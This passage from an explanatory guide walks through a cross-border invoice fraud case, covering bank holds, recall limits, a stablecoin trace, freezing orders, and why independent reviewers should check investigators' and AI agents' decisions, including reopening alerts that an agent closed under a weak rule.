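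The hold in step 3 protects the €700,000 but comes too late for the rest. The recall request may not recover the rest, because the receiving bank may need its customer's consent or a legal order to return it. If the account holder had sent part of the money to another bank in Hong Kong, the two banks might have been able to share information about it. A recent law there legally protects such sharing between banks, according to GRC Report's *Hong Kong Banks Enter 2026 on Solid Footing*.

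The best chance to save the €1.3 million was at the Hong Kong bank, before anyone had reported the fraud. Suppose the trading company normally received payments of about €20,000. A payment of €2 million would probably have raised an alert, but with a two-day backlog nobody would have read it by Wednesday. An agent allowed to hold payments could have stopped the first large transfer to the dealer. The duty investigator would then have had four hours to ask what the transfer was for. She might still have released it if the account holder had produced a convincing forged contract.

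In step 6, investigator A has only 12 hours. She finds that the stolen stablecoins passed through an address that also held other money. From that address, €900,000 went to the exchange and €400,000 went elsewhere. She accepts the agent's assessment that the €900,000 was stolen, so the lawyer asks the exchange to freeze the account. This is reasonable at this stage, when delay could lose the money, as long as the lawyer says in the request that the money's origin is uncertain.

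If A reviewed the court evidence in step 8, she would be approving her own judgement. By then an exchange may have frozen someone's account because of that judgement, so she would have a strong reason not to find a mistake. Investigator B therefore repeats the trace using the ledger, the starting transfers and the taint rule chosen by the lawyer, without seeing A's path. If B finds that most of the €900,000 belonged to someone else, the lawyer has to tell the judge and the exchange. If B agrees with A, B can swear to a trace she did herself.

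At the manufacturer, too, the manager who approved the payment may not want to believe that the invoice was forged, so a colleague makes the call in step 1. At the Hong Kong bank, the investigator who confirmed the hold shouldn't decide any complaint the account holder makes about it.

Step 9 concerns a judgement made before the fraud. Two weeks earlier, the Hong Kong bank's agent had closed an alert about the same account because an invoice from the customer seemed to explain a €40,000 transfer. The model owner had classed such alerts as low-risk. If he reviewed the closure, he would be judging his own rule, and he could easily check only that the agent had followed it. The independent tester has to ask whether the rule itself was sound. If she finds 60 other alerts that the agent closed because of a customer's invoice, the bank should reopen them all and have a person approve such closures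 from then on.

A small firm may not have a second investigator or an independent tester. It can hire an outside investigator to review the evidence behind its few most important decisions, such as applying for a freezing order. Two days of an investigator's time is a small expense beside a €900,000 claim, but it could cost more than a €2,000 claim is worth. For small claims, the same person may have to check the trace twice. The second time, she should start again from the ledger without looking at her first answer, and the firm should record that nobody else checked the trace.
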